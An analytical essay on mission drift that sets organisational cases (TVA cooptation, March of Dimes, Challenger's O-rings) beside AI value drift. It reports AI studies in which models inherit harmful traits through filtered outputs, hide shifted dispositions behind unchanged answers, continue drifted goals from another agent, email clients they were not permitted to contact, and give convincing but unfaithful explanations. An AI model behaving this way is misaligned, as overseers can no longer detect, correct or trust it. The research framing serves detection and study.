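Takahashi thought the simulation treated the organisation too much as a single mass, and rebuilt it with individuals who meet, talk and apply for jobs. In his version the chance that a member leaves in a given period is

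chance of leaving = (1 − C)³ × A + E

where C is the member's score from 0 to 1, A is how strongly a poor fit drives people out, and E covers every other reason. If A is 0.5 and E is 0.02, for instance, someone with a score of 0.2 has a 28 per cent chance of leaving and someone with a score of 0.9 has a 2 per cent chance. Under these rules turnover helps. When Takahashi raised it from low to medium, the average score after 100 periods rose by about 3.5 points out of 100, and going from medium to high added another 2. The vacancies went to people whom recruiters had already begun to socialise, and who on average had higher scores than the people they replaced. This happened even though higher turnover also made the simulated recruiters less choosy.

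Faster growth lowered the average by about 2 points at each step because a growing organisation had to accept weaker applicants. Takahashi admits that this follows almost directly from how he set up hiring. Management's efforts had little effect until they outweighed the natural decay, after which members also kept up one another's scores.

Two assumptions make the culture in this simulation hard to lose. When two members meet, only the one with the lower score changes, so cynicism never spreads from one colleague to another, though Takahashi acknowledges that it might. Management also always pulls towards the same culture, whose score is fixed at 1, and managers never retire or change what they want. The simulation can therefore show how well a workforce holds a given set of values, but not how the values themselves change, as they must in mission drift.

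Manian, Potts and colleagues (2018) used the language in 10.24 million internal emails to trace how employees of a mid-sized technology firm adapted to its culture. Employees who adapted quickly at the start were less likely to be dismissed, though no less likely to resign. Those who had fitted in but then began to fit less well were likely to resign later. So enculturation and the departure of misfits both seem real. But the study leaves the same gap, because it measured fit with the firm's culture as it was at the time. Employees who all drifted together would still have fitted in.

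### An illustrative example

Simple arithmetic shows how much the target matters. The numbers here are invented. Founders hold the purpose at a strength of 1, and recruits arrive at 0.5. Each year a share p of the staff leaves and the same number of recruits arrive, and they quickly move a fraction k of the way from their own level towards the average of current staff. If that average is a, then after a year

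new average − 0.5 = (a − 0.5) × (1 − p(1 − k))

With p at 0.2, so that a fifth of the staff changes every year, the results are as follows.

| How far recruits move towards current staff (k) | Average after 10 years | Time until half of the founders' lead over recruits is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | about 3 years |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | about 7 years |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | about 17 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | never |

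Enculturation greatly slows the loss but can't prevent it unless the copying is perfect. Each group of recruits learns from people who are slightly below the founders' level, and in the long run the average approaches the recruits' own level of 0.5.

Now suppose that recruits learn nothing from their colleagues, but that each year everyone who stays moves 30 per cent of the way back to the founding purpose, perhaps because the organisation takes its founding text seriously in training. The average then settles where

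a = 0.8 × (0.7a + 0.3) + 0.2 × 0.5

which gives about 0.77. The founding purpose serves as an anchor here, a fixed reference that corrects later behaviour. The loss is never fully repaired, because new people keep arriving, but it stops. With the anchor and strong enculturation together (k at 0.8) the average settles at about 0.93. Better recruitment also helps: if recruits arrive at 0.7 and learn nothing from colleagues, the anchored average is about 0.86. Without an anchor, better recruitment only raises the level to which the organisation eventually sinks.

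Takahashi's management works as an anchor of this kind, since it pulls every member towards a culture that never changes. His results are therefore reassuring mainly for organisations that have such an anchor. The example also leaves out the departure of misfits. Such departures would slow the loss further if the misfits were the people who held the purpose least strongly, but after a drift they may well be those who hold it most strongly.

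### When replacing people is a gain

So far newcomers have appeared only as people who know less. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, treats them differently in one of the best-known models of organisational learning. The model has an organisation of 50 people and a reality with 30 features, each of which is either 1 or −1. At the start, each person is randomly given a belief, or no opinion, about each feature. The organisation also has a "code" of official beliefs, which starts empty.

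People and the code then learn from each other. In each period, a person who disagrees with a belief in the code adopts it with probability p₁, the rate of socialisation. The code moves towards the majority view among people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code's, at a speed set by p₂. Nobody observes reality directly. Eventually everyone's beliefs match the code, including its errors, and learning stops.

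March ran the model 80 times for each setting. The organisation ended up knowing most when the code learned quickly from people who learned slowly from the code. A person who disagrees with the code may be right, but the code can learn from them only while they still disagree. If p₁, the chance that a person adopts the code's belief in a given period, is 0.9, a dissenting belief has a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving three periods in which the code opposes it. If p₁ is 0.1, the chance is 73 per cent.

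Turnover also preserves disagreement. When socialisation is slow, people already differ enough, and more turnover only loses knowledge. March found that moderate turnover improved the code when socialisation was fast. Recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but the code already contained what those people knew, and a few recruits were right about something it had wrong. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which added more realistic features to the model, also found that a low level of turnover helped and partly made up for overly fast socialisation.

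The gain depends on there being a correct answer to learn. In March's model, the organisation's code adapts to people whose beliefs match reality better than its own, but no external fact settles whether a lender ought to serve the poorest. A relief agency could learn from a newcomer that its lorries take the wrong road, and pursue the same purpose better. If the newcomer thinks the agency should not provide relief at all, the model cannot establish whether the agency should listen. Real organisations tend to copy their most successful members, and if they judge success by a measure such as loan volume, they may adopt those people's aims along with their methods. The openness that improves an organisation's knowledge could therefore also weaken its commitment to its purpose.

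### New versions of a model

Developers replace AI models far more completely than organisations replace staff. In the example, replacing the old version with a new one sets p to 1, so the formula just multiplies the lead by k. If each version got its values only from its predecessor and kept 80 per cent of the lead, half of the lead would be gone after about three versions. Developers don't normally work like that. They can train each version afresh against the specification, which acts as the anchor. But Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that training increasingly feeds a model's own filtered outputs back into its weights, so the share of its values that comes from predecessors is probably growing.

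Users may not know that a model has been replaced, because providers update models without renaming them. Kaplan reviews several studies that compared versions. One, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024), found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In another, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart and under the same name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Developers may have intended some of these changes, and intended change isn't drift. Models also vary from one answer to the next. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that a single version gave inconsistent answers 2.8 per cent of the time for one model and 7.0 per cent for the other, and few studies report this figure.

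Kaplan's own experiments suggest that a changed disposition can also stay hidden. He trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasons before it answers. Its answers looked the same as those of a copy trained only on correct advice until three quarters of the advice was harmful, but measurements of its internal activity shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. With reasoning turned off, its answers shifted steadily too. A developer who compared old and new versions only in their usual settings could miss such a difference.

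In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can inherit traits from another model's output even when that output does not mention them. They told a model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. The researchers then repeated the experiment with numbers from a model that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure computer code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the model trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for models trained on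 numbers from normal models.

Nothing like this happens in an office, where a recruit can't absorb a colleague's values from a column of figures. It also means that developers can't prevent the transfer by reading the training material and removing whatever looks bad. However, the effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, if the two start from the same weights, a small enough training step on anything the teacher produces will not move the student away from the teacher. The student changes in the teacher's direction because the two networks are built alike, which makes this closer to heredity than to enculturation. A developer can avoid this kind of transfer by using a teacher from another model family.

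This kind of inheritance should pass on good values as readily as bad ones, so it is not in itself drift. Faithful copying keeps the average at 1 in the last row of the table. The danger is that an accidental change in one version can reach the next without appearing in anything a person could read. Recruits come from outside and sometimes know better than the organisation they join. If March's result carries over to AI, a model that learns mostly from its predecessor's output has less with which to correct its predecessor's mistakes.

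### Taking over another agent's work

An AI system can also replace another in the middle of a task, without any training. Menon and colleagues took the record of one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini, managing a simulated stock portfolio, was told to maximise profit but drifted from that goal. Seven newer models or variants each continued the run ten times, for ten more steps, while still receiving messages that urged them to pursue environmental goals. Qwen3-235B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off, generally took the portfolio further off course. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with reasoning on and usually identified the right goal, but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably followed the original instructions.

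GPT-5-mini, too, failed in a harder handover. GPT-4o-mini was told to cut emissions for 32 steps and then return to pursuing profit, and it ran the portfolio for those 32 steps and ten more before other models took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got the portfolio fully back to the profit goal within ten steps. Most of the others fell short because they kept the old environmental holdings. Arike and colleagues had likewise found that agents tend to drift more in what they fail to do than in what they do. New managers behave in much the same way when they approve good projects but never close the bad ones they inherited.

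Models sometimes also followed records they had written themselves, so a record's content seems to matter more than who wrote it. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instructions to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched to the new goal. Precedent can also help a model keep to its original goal. Arike and colleagues observed that agents under pressure often did so by repeating the pattern of their own first replies.

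An employer would want to screen for this before hiring. Menon and colleagues tried an obvious test, in which the operator's instructions named one goal and a user's message named the opposite one. The two GPT-5 models obeyed the operator in every run. Qwen3-235B was the next most obedient to the operator, although it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, although they had resisted drift better in several other tests. A model's obedience to a direct order is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to inherited drift.

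Inherited drift is weaker in some settings. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency department, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, under pressure from deaths and administrators' messages to go by medical need. When newer models took over a queue that had drifted from this rule, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. The researchers think this is most likely because the task is simpler, since an agent can correct a queue by sorting it. Each model ran only five times in this setting. In the stock-market takeovers, the drifted record always came from the same weak model, GPT-4o-mini. Nobody therefore knows how common inherited drift would be in ordinary use.

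Sometimes the new agent never receives the purpose. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small Hong Kong investment firm that wanted an agent to email quarterly updates to clients. The law allowed it to email only people who had consented, but in many small firms a compliance officer remembers that rule and nobody writes it down. One version of the agent's instructions listed who was eligible, and the other described its role only as helping with client communications and reporting. A simulated manager then sent six messages asking for larger numbers. The agent contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs with the rule written down and in 13 of 15 without it. In the worst run it emailed 220 people, when only 14 were eligible.

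Strictly, the agent in the second condition didn't drift, since nobody had given it the purpose it departed from. The firm drifted, as organisations often do when an experienced employee leaves and the successor gets only a job title and a list of tasks. This is easy to fix in an AI system because an operator can restate the purpose to the agent at every step, which few employees would tolerate.

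### Fixed weights do not retire

Much of what makes turnover dangerous for organisations has no counterpart in a model whose weights stay fixed. Staff age, forget the early days and leave for better jobs, while a developer can copy the same weights exactly for a million users. An organisation can't bring back its staff of twenty years ago to ask what they would have done, but a developer can keep a withdrawn model's weights unchanged, which makes stored earlier versions a possible remedy for drift.

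AI systems also lack the protection that turnover gives organisations. In Schneider's account, people who fit an organisation badly leave on their own, so nobody has to identify them. A model that fits its specification badly stays in use until people notice and replace it, so developers have to use testing to catch the kind of poor fit that organisations partly correct through resignations.

AI developers retire and change jobs. If the people who wrote a specification leave, their successors will train the next version of the AI system from the text and their own idea of what it means.

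## How can a charter come to mean something else, and when is that learning rather than drift?

Anyone who trains a model from an old text has to decide what its words mean in cases it doesn't cover. Organisations have to do the same with their charters, and this can change their purpose even though nobody edits the text. Some of these changes look like betrayal and others like good sense, and scholars of organisations disagree about how to tell them apart.

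### Local partners in the Tennessee Valley

The American sociologist Philip Selznick described one such change in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress had set up the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to develop a poor region of the American South. The agency built dams to control floods and produce electricity, made fertiliser, and had a loosely worded duty to plan for the valley's general welfare. Its leaders promised to work through the valley's existing institutions instead of giving orders from above.

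In farming, that meant handing much of the programme to the state agricultural colleges and their farm advisers. The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which spoke mostly for better-off farmers. Selznick, who spent about a year studying the agency from the inside, found that the TVA's own agricultural staff came to represent the colleges within it. These staff opposed the Farm Security Administration, a federal agency that helped tenants and other poor farmers. They also got the TVA to buy less of the land around its new reservoirs that it had meant to keep for public use. Agricultural colleges for Black students had almost no part in the programme.

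Selznick called this process cooptation, in which an organisation brings outside interests into its policy-making to ward off a threat to its stability or survival. The TVA gained local allies who helped protect it, including its politically contested electricity business, and those allies got a say in what the farm programme was for. Congress did not have to change the agency's founding act for this to happen, and the TVA's leaders could go on calling the arrangement grass-roots democracy.

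The case is less clear as evidence of drift. Harcourt Morgan, who led the farm programme, was a former president of the University of Tennessee and one of the TVA's three original directors, so the colleges had an ally on the board from the beginning. The act was also vague about farming, so the farm programme arguably had no purpose to drift from until the colleges supplied one.

An AI developer may bargain for allies, even though its AI system doesn't. If the developer lets its largest customers decide what counts as a helpful answer and trains the model on their ratings, "helpful" in the specification can come to mean whatever those customers want. The cooptation happens in the company, and training passes the result to the model.

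### Rules that change while the text stands

Political scientists have sorted such changes by how they come about. Jacob Hacker wrote about the American welfare state in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), and Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen edited a wider collection, *Beyond Continuity* (2005). Three of their categories matter most here. They call one of these drift, but it is narrower than mission drift, so it is labelled policy drift in the table.

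| Process | What happens | Example | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy drift | The rule stays the same while the world around it changes, and so its effect changes. | The US federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to the end of 2025, while prices rose by about half. | A developer writes a rule on honesty for a chatbot, and the rule later governs an agent that negotiates with strangers. |
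| Layering | People add new rules beside the old one, and the additions come to matter more. | Congress left the Social Security pension in place but gave tax relief to private retirement accounts, where savers bear the risk. | A developer leaves the specification alone and adds product instructions and further rounds of training. |
| Conversion | People turn the existing rule to a new purpose. | American courts applied the Sherman Act of 1890, which Congress had aimed mainly at business monopolies, to strikes and boycotts by trade unions. | Staff who build the graders treat "helpful" as meaning that users come back. |

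The TVA's farm programme is closest to conversion. Layering can start with a change that looks purely administrative. Grimes and colleagues cite research on American liberal arts colleges that adopted enrolment management, a set of techniques for recruiting students and setting their fees. The techniques brought in market values that clashed with the colleges' older commitment to teaching.

A fixed text is a poor defence against policy drift, since the fixed text causes it. Hacker also pointed out that some people may want the text to stay as it is. People who want a lower minimum wage don't need to win a vote to cut it, because they can block every increase and let inflation reduce its value. A change that nobody voted for may therefore still be deliberate, which is worth checking before calling any drift accidental.

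### After the polio vaccine

In *The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills studied the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity that was about to lose its purpose by achieving it. Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs to an illness his doctors diagnosed as polio, founded it in 1938. Its yearly campaign, the March of Dimes, collected small donations from millions of people to pay for patients' care and for research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. By the time a huge trial showed in 1955 that the vaccine worked, the charity had a national network of volunteers, and the disease they had organised to fight was about to disappear.

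Sills called it "goal succession" when an organisation replaces a goal it has reached or can no longer pursue. In 1958, the year after his book came out, the Foundation announced that it would take up birth defects and, for a time, arthritis. Now called March of Dimes, it still works on the health of mothers and babies.

Sociologists of the 1950s also described less happy outcomes. The Townsend movement had campaigned for generous old-age pensions. When Social Security took away most of its cause, its local clubs lived on as social gatherings and its leaders turned to selling vitamins. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, by contrast, kept condemning alcohol after the United States repealed Prohibition in 1933, and lost much of its membership and standing.

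Most people approve of the March of Dimes' move from polio to birth defects. The charity had nearly finished its work on polio, it announced the change, and its fundraisers and research committees were useful for both causes. But the same events also fit a sceptic's account of goal displacement, in which staff and volunteers wanted their organisation to survive and looked for a disease that would justify it.

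They differ over what the original purpose was. If it was to defeat polio, the Foundation dropped it, but if it was to protect children from crippling disease, the Foundation carried on. The founders had no reason to choose between these purposes in 1938, because everything they planned served both. After the vaccine, their successors had to choose, and they could not find the answer in the founding documents.

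### One mission or several

Grimes and colleagues would expect people to disagree about such cases, since audiences judge how authentic a departure is separately from how well it responds to a changing world. Two of their examples come from Disney. In the early 1980s, critics thought *Trenchcoat*, a film with adult themes, was wrong for a family company. About twenty years later, Disney released a film under its family label with a warning for parents of children under 13, and industry experts saw a reasonable response to changing tastes. Audiences can also fault an organisation for staying the same. Blockbuster, a chain of video shops, noticed around 1999 that people were finding new ways to get films, but it did not rent DVDs online until 2004, and audiences judged it out of touch.

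Grimes and colleagues derive two predictions from such examples. A departure should look more authentic when leaders coordinate it, since people then assume the leaders intended it. It should look more responsive when it changes the core of the business and not just the edges. Both predictions are theoretical, and the article illustrates them but doesn't test them on data.

Cecilia Varendh-Mansson, Tyler Wry and Ariane Szafarz objected in their reply, *Anchors Aweigh? Then Time to Head Upstream* (2020), that the theory assumes each organisation has one clear mission that everybody accepts. Most organisations have several missions, so what counts as drift depends on how they combine them.

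If an organisation has a single mission, drift is fairly easy to recognise. If it keeps its missions in separate departments, each with its own supporters, one group can see a decision as faithful while another sees it as drift. The hardest case is an organisation that blends its missions into one. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues give the example of a nanotechnology start-up that puts more effort into basic research. It may be drifting away from selling products, or it may be investing in better products for later. There is no clear reference point, because the mission is partly the balance between the two goals.

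Grimes and colleagues think that conflicting values around an organisation cause drift by pushing it into inconsistent action. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues agree about organisations with one mission, but argue that those with several may need the conflict, because no goal can displace the others unnoticed if each has people who care about it.

Varendh-Mansson and colleagues' last objection is that the theory counts planned departures as drift, whereas earlier writers had used the word for a slow, unintended process that people often recognise only afterwards. Including planned departures blurs drift into strategic change, and the word may then no longer have a distinct meaning. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also doubt that audiences forgive planned departures more readily, since other research finds that people judge clear and deliberate violations of expectations more harshly. Yunus,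 for example, attacked microlenders for deliberately becoming commercial companies. His criticism lost force, they say, once others argued that only public capital could fund enough loans to reach the people who needed them.

In *Beyond hybridity* (2020), Grimes, Williams and Zhao reply that they had already dealt with the main objection in their earlier article, and that their critics rely too heavily on the distinction between organisations with one purpose and "hybrids" with two or more. They argue that all organisations have complex values, even those with a single official purpose.

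That describes organisations convincingly, but it makes the problem of the reference point worse. If every organisation contains competing values, each resembles the nanotechnology start-up to some extent. Grimes and colleagues can say that the organisation's public image supplies the reference point, but different audiences may hold different images. The critics have the stronger case on intention, at least for anyone who wants to prevent drift, because a remedy for gradual, unnoticed change will do little about an announced move into a new business.

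### Words that meet new cases

Developers put words such as "harm" and "honesty" into a specification, and the model has to rely on its training on past data to apply them to situations the developers never saw. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that any fixed statement of values will serve an AI system less and less well as the system becomes more capable and independent.

His argument has three premises, each from an old debate in philosophy. David Hume observed that facts alone never establish what anyone ought to do. A record that someone preferred one answer to another looks the same whether the choice expressed a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding. Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single scale can settle every conflict between them. Spizzirri calls the third premise the extended frame problem. A widely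 used AI system changes the world in which people settled the meaning of the words, so the old categories stop fitting.

Researchers have partial remedies for each difficulty, but Spizzirri thinks the remedies undermine one another. Collecting more data on people's choices helps only if those choices reflect a consistent set of values, which Berlin denied. Keeping several values separate instead of forcing them onto one scale works only if each value's meaning stays the same, and the extended frame problem implies that it won't.

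Two examples illustrate the last premise. Developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to write clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answer. "Transparency" can now mean either a clear explanation or a faithful one, and the training covers only the first. "Consent" can also come to have two meanings. Developers train an assistant to get the user's approval before important actions. Users come to trust it, partly because trusting users are easier to help, and approve things they would once have refused. The assistant has their explicit consent, but its own behaviour helped to produce it.

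Spizzirri grants that it helps if developers keep updating the values, but says this produces only "a fresher dead snapshot", because the model still works towards a fixed target between updates. Continual learning doesn't solve the problem by itself either, because he defines a system as closed if its objective and its concepts are fixed, even if its weights change every second. He wants a system whose understanding of values develops through continuing contact with people and with the results of its own actions.

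The examples are better than the general argument. Spizzirri supports the claim that the danger is real with findings that models with tools and more independence misbehave more often than one would expect from ordinary tests. But a model can misbehave in a new setting while every word keeps its old meaning, so these findings aren't evidence for the extended frame problem in particular. The transparency example has a fairly easy answer. The developers wanted clear explanations so that people would know what the system was doing, and an unfaithful explanation defeats that aim, so anyone who knows the reason for the rule can tell which of the two meanings to keep. Consent is harder, because people have always disagreed about how much influence makes a choice no longer one's own.

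Spizzirri's remedy also makes drift harder to define, because if a system may revise its own concepts of value, its original concepts are no longer a reference point. He accepts that its values will then change, and he considers this healthy as long as the system responds to moral considerations and not to whatever is rewarded. But he does not yet offer a test for which of these an actual system is responding to, and he notes that the rules for monitoring it could themselves become fixed and outdated. He thinks a fixed specification is often good enough for limited tools under human supervision.

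### OpenAI amends its specification

OpenAI took a more conventional route on 29 October 2026 by publishing a new version of its Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that its models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. It reorganised the text around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. That definition can cover cases nobody has listed, but the model must work out what is foreseeable.

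This amendment isn't drift by the narrower definition, since OpenAI changed the text itself and said so. Publication also let outsiders check the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The absolute limits were the same, and the order in which instructions take priority was essentially the same. But "Love humanity" and "be curious" had lost their own sections. OpenAI described this as removing style guidance, and Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity was not a matter of style. He also objected that a rule about controlling side effects had moved from the level that only OpenAI can change to one that users can override. An open amendment can contain changes that its drafters consider minor and some readers do not, but readers can at least find them and complain.

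The amendment makes drift harder to measure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's current models did not yet fully reflect the new text. For a while, a model could behave exactly as its developers had trained it to and still depart from the specification, because only the specification had changed. A tester looking for value drift therefore has to compare the model with the version of the specification its developers used in training, since a comparison with the latest text would also pick up this gap.

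In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also addressed how far a model may interpret its instructions. It warns that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail in unforeseen cases, but that one which "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model may point out consequences people have overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its guess about their eventual decision as a decision they have made. OpenAI says the same approach applies to its own instructions, including those in the Spec. Earlier in the year, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had likewise explained that benefiting humanity is not a goal for OpenAI's models to pursue on their own initiative.

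This rule bars the model from conversion. The model can report to OpenAI that a word no longer fits, but only OpenAI can change what the word requires. How well the rule works depends on whether training teaches it to the model. Mowshowitz's main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases, where the meaning of a word is in doubt.

He also notes that the five values often conflict, which puts a model in the position of the nanotechnology start-up. Suppose it begins to refuse more questions about drug doses. It may be drifting away from respect for people's agency, or it may have learned something about how people misuse such answers. We can't tell which from the text alone, because it doesn't fix the balance between respecting agency and preventing misuse. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues' point about conflict may offer some comfort,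 since the other values a model is trained on could pull it back when one begins to dominate. That is conjecture, because their evidence concerns firms rather than models.

### Three signs that values have changed

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most direct attempt to separate drift from learning. It examines whether an institution run by advanced AI systems could keep the same goals for a very long time. Such an institution could store its goal as a mind, for example an AI system that understands what "preserving democracy" means, and start a fresh copy whenever a difficult question came up. But the copy would have to learn about the current world before it could answer, and learning might change its values. The paper proposes three signs of such a change.

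**Contradiction** is the safest sign of drift. It occurs when the original version stated its values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the better-informed version now wants something incompatible with them. This sign works only where the original was clear, and it doesn't reveal conversion, because the people who carry out a conversion keep within the charter's words. A judge who applied the Sherman Act to a union could point out that a boycott restrains trade, and the TVA's farm programme didn't contradict the agency's founding act.

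**Rejection by an earlier version.** An earlier, less-informed version reads a short, accurate summary of what the later, better-informed version wants, and is confident that this breaks a rule it never wanted broken. Finnveden and colleagues suggest assigning AI systems to look for accurate summaries that would provoke such a rejection, and letting earlier versions question later ones at length. A developer who has kept a model's old weights could try this.

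Whether the earlier version objects to a change may depend on how the change is summarised. A donor of 1938 who is told only that the polio Foundation now spends its money on birth defects might well feel cheated. If the summary also mentions that a vaccine has almost ended polio, the donor may be delighted. Both summaries are accurate, but a system that searches for objections will choose the shorter one. Requiring that the change break a rule the earlier version never wanted broken removes some of these false alarms, since few donors would have insisted on polio research after the end of polio.

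The sign can also fail in the opposite direction, by missing drift. A TVA director of 1933 who heard that the agency was working closely with local farm colleges would probably have been pleased, because the change appeared to match the agency's ideals. An earlier version of a model may also lack the concepts to understand what has changed. Finnveden and colleagues themselves raise the related problem that an AI system's goals depend on its other concepts, and it is unclear what happens to the goals if those concepts shift in meaning.

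The better-informed version reaches a different judgement if it hears the same arguments in a different order, or if something else changes that it agrees should be irrelevant. In a small invented example, a judge's view is a number that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the position supported by each argument the judge hears. One argument supports a view of 1 and another a view of −1. The judge's view ends at −0.25 if the argument for 1 comes first, and at 0.25 if it comes second.

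| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| −1, then 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The judge reaches opposite conclusions from the same evidence, depending on which argument came last. Finnveden and colleagues propose starting many copies of the original system, giving them the arguments in different orders and letting them compare conclusions. In the example, the average over both orders is 0, so the effect of order cancels out. They expect the method to remove much, but not all, of the arbitrariness in real decisions.

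This test can't detect a steady pull in one direction. If training has made a model sycophantic, it may side with the user whatever order the arguments come in, and all the copies will give the same answer. The test can also give a false positive when the original values leave a question almost evenly balanced. Trivial things will then tip the answer because the values were ambiguous, not because they changed.

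The TVA could have passed all three tests, even though it is one of the best-known cases of an organisation whose purpose changed while the text of its charter stayed the same. The tests work best for changes that are blatant, shocking or erratic. They are poor at detecting a change that stays within the wording, sounds agreeable in summary and always goes in the same direction, and reward can be expected to produce such changes.

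### The cost of forbidding change

An institution that can't tell drift from learning could decide to prevent both. Finnveden and colleagues describe ways it could do this. If its AI systems keep disagreeing about an argument, it could stop them from considering it, choose some safe but inferior option, and build simpler systems to detect the argument and keep it away from the rest. It could avoid any philosophical question it didn't need to answer. At the extreme, it could halt technical progress and social change so that no situation arose that its founders had not already considered.

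Worryingly, an institution might be able to preserve its values by forbidding anyone to examine them. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even an incoherent set of values could last this way, though they are describing what would be feasible and say they hope few institutions would refuse such inquiry. Stopping technological development could also be fatal in the very long run, for instance if it kept a civilisation from leaving the Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. If careful moral thinking tends to lead everyone towards similar conclusions, an institution that forbids it also gives up the chance to find out that its founders were wrong.

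Developers now face a milder form of the same choice. A model limited to the harms listed in its rules will overlook newly discovered ones. If developers instead let it judge what else counts as harm, they may not notice when its judgements stop serving the rules' purpose. OpenAI intends for the model to raise doubts and for people to decide, but this avoids both problems only if people have time to answer. An agent that makes thousands of decisions a day will have to make most of them alone.

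## How do small tolerated departures add up to a change of course?

Anyone who makes thousands of small decisions will sometimes depart from the standard, and usually nothing bad happens. The trouble starts when people treat a departure that did no harm as a reason to allow the next one. The two best-known studies of this process concern fatal accidents. Neither of the organisations involved had given up its purpose, but the inquiries into the accidents left an unusually full record of who accepted which departures, and why.

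### The seals on the shuttle's boosters

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked from a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep the gas in, the second as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. NASA moved far from that standard over the history of the joints.

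| When | What tests or flights showed | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure the joint opened slightly, although the design assumed it would close. | Thiokol saw no serious problem. Some NASA engineers called the design unacceptable, but managers kept it, with larger rings and thicker shims. |
| 1980 | Nobody knew whether the backup ring would seal once pressure passed 40 per cent of its maximum. | NASA still listed the joint as having a backup. |
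| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a main ring. | Managers did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight. |
| December 1982 | New tests convinced managers that the backup could not be relied on above that pressure. | NASA listed the joint as having no backup, and kept flying. |
| July 1985 | A backup ring in a nozzle joint had eroded, which meant that the main ring had failed. | NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, and the booster manager waived it for each later flight. |

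NASA became willing to fly with more kinds of faults. It first accepted a joint that opened, then burnt rings, and then the loss of the backup. The damage itself did not grow steadily from flight to flight. The Presidential Commission noted that the worst-damaged main ring found in that type of joint on a recovered booster came from the second flight.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, each round followed the same steps. A test or flight gave a sign of danger, which NASA formally acknowledged. Engineers reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next review then started from what the last one had accepted.

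Suppose reviewers allow any fault up to 20 per cent worse than the worst they have already accepted. After ten rounds they could be accepting faults about six times as bad as the first, although no single step looked large. An AI developer could make the same mistake by approving each version of a model because it behaves only slightly worse than the one before.

### Why nobody thought they were breaking the rules

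In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the people involved saw nothing wrong. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and something unexpected happened to some part of it on every mission, so a damaged ring was not alarming in itself. After a flight with damage, the next flight often had less or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. Engineers thought that anything quite new was unlikely to happen again, but when the same damage kept recurring, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

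The staff also followed NASA's procedures. Before every launch, they presented their evidence at a formal review where other specialists could challenge it, and they believed that by following all the rules they had done everything possible to make the flight safe. But the rules governed how people reached a decision and did not fix how much damage was too much, so the staff could follow them faithfully while that limit changed.

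Senior officials knew about the O-rings but relied on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious the problem was. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy because the way NASA divided up its work, rather than anyone's wish to hide bad news, kept overseers from seeing the danger. Schedule pressure also contributed. NASA grounded the shuttle for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not stop flying to fully study a problem that the vehicle seemed to tolerate.

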